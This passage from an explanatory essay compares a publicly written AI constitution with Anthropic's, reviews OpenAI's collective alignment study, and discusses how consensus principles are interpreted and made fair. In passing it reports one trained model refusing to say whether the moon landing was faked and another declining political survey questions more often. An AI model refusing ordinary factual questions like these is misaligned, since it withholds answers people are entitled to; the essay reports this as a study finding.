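The resulting "constitution" had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues estimate that about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

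In constitutional training, a language model does much of the work that human raters do in ordinary preference training. It reads two responses to a prompt and judges which one better follows a principle, and these judgements train a reward model. The researchers trained one small Claude model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
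|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | lower in all nine categories | higher |

The clearest difference is the reduction in bias, which was especially large for disability and fits the emphasis on accessibility. Huang and colleagues report harm scores of 0 for the public model and 22 for the other, a barely significant difference. But they label the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own post about the experiment, reports no significant difference.

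The researchers also compared individual replies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On opinion-survey questions about politics, the public model seems to have declined to answer more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both patterns to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. The people who rated the models came from a different platform than those who voted on the rules. The DeepMind participants, by contrast, judged text that a model had written for them.

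### What have developers done since?

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries saw a set of prompts where the best reply is debatable. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to its rules, postponed others and rejected the rest.

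The 80% doesn't show that people support the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' views for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI also didn't show participants the proposed changes to check that it had understood their views correctly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI continues to invest in this kind of public feedback.

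Anthropic's own staff led the writing of its current constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a statement of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and they thank colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic (2026) has also published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans' hopes and fears about AI, in which 64% feared it would cause job losses. Developers can learn from this what worries people, but not how a chatbot should reply to them.

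### From accepting a sentence to holding a value

People can accept the same statement and apply it differently, so wide acceptance doesn't show that they share a value. Nearly everyone might accept "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible", but some of them will want a chatbot to give both sides of a dispute about vaccines, and others will want it to report the scientific consensus. Training a model on the statement means choosing one reading. OpenAI gives a similar example from its own rules. The instruction that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" has several reasonable interpretations, which lead to different rankings of the same replies.

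People may also accept a statement for different reasons or only as a compromise. This matters more for an AI system than for a town council, which can adopt a compromise on school speed limits without extending it to other issues. A model trained on that compromise will generalise from it to cases nobody discussed, and how it should generalise depends on why people accepted it.

Selecting for consensus also removes the hardest conflicts. Participants in the Anthropic experiment proposed both that AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither proposal had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution. Leaving them out is fair to both sides, but a model will still face situations where liberty and welfare conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.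 When principles the public chose conflict, the model's other training presumably determines what it does.

Some ratings may not reflect any settled view. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters sometimes report a stable preference, sometimes form one while answering, and sometimes have none. Researchers lack good tools for telling these cases apart. Bakker and colleagues' consistency check tests only whether a view lasts an hour. Conitzer and colleagues discuss correcting people's answers to recover their "true" values, but warn that developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

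Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make the same kind of argument about groups in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They hold that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. A poll, a Polis map and a machine-written statement can each represent it reasonably well and still differ. Revel and Pénigaud think such results should help a public understand itself but not bind it.

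Some people were also never asked. The Anthropic experiment left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, who may still be affected by it, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Conitzer and colleagues add small children and animals, whose interests somebody else would have to represent. Even among those who took part, one person's scores may not be comparable with another's.

### Fair terms instead of shared values

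Perhaps an AI system doesn't need to learn shared values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues, in work that Huang and colleagues build on, that the aim of alignment is to find principles for AI that "are widely held to be fair", not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People with different values can accept such principles if the process that produced them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

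This is a good answer to the objection about reasons and compromises. Neighbours with different religions can agree on rules about noise, and it doesn't matter that they accept the rules for different reasons. If a developer is looking for fair terms for living together, a compromise can be the right result, and ratings of a consensus statement are more relevant evidence than they would be if the developer were looking for shared values.

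But Gabriel's view makes the procedure much more important, because the principles get their authority from it. Huang and colleagues say their method is one possible approach to a fair process, since every participant could propose statements and vote equally. That is true of the voting, but the organisers chose the opening statements, removed about three-quarters of the submissions, set the threshold and wrote the final wording. They published these choices, which lets others challenge them, but the participants had no say in them. Group-aware consensus also protects only groups whose votes form a cluster, so it would not protect a small minority, such as people with a rare disability, whose members are spread across both clusters.

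Fair terms also need somebody to interpret them. When neighbours disagree about what a noise rule means, they can go back to the people who wrote it or to a court. A trained model applies its principles in millions of conversations, and the people who accepted those principles don't see how it does so. If Revel and Pénigaud are right that any picture of the collective will is provisional, people should also have a regular way to reconsider the terms.

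Developers could test part of this with fairly little effort. Anthropic asked people for rules, not judgments of cases, and OpenAI had people judge cases without reviewing the rules. A developer could have the same people do both, then show them how the trained model behaves when two of their principles conflict. If they accepted the rules but rejected the model's behaviour, the developer would know that accepting the rules had been a poor guide to what they wanted.
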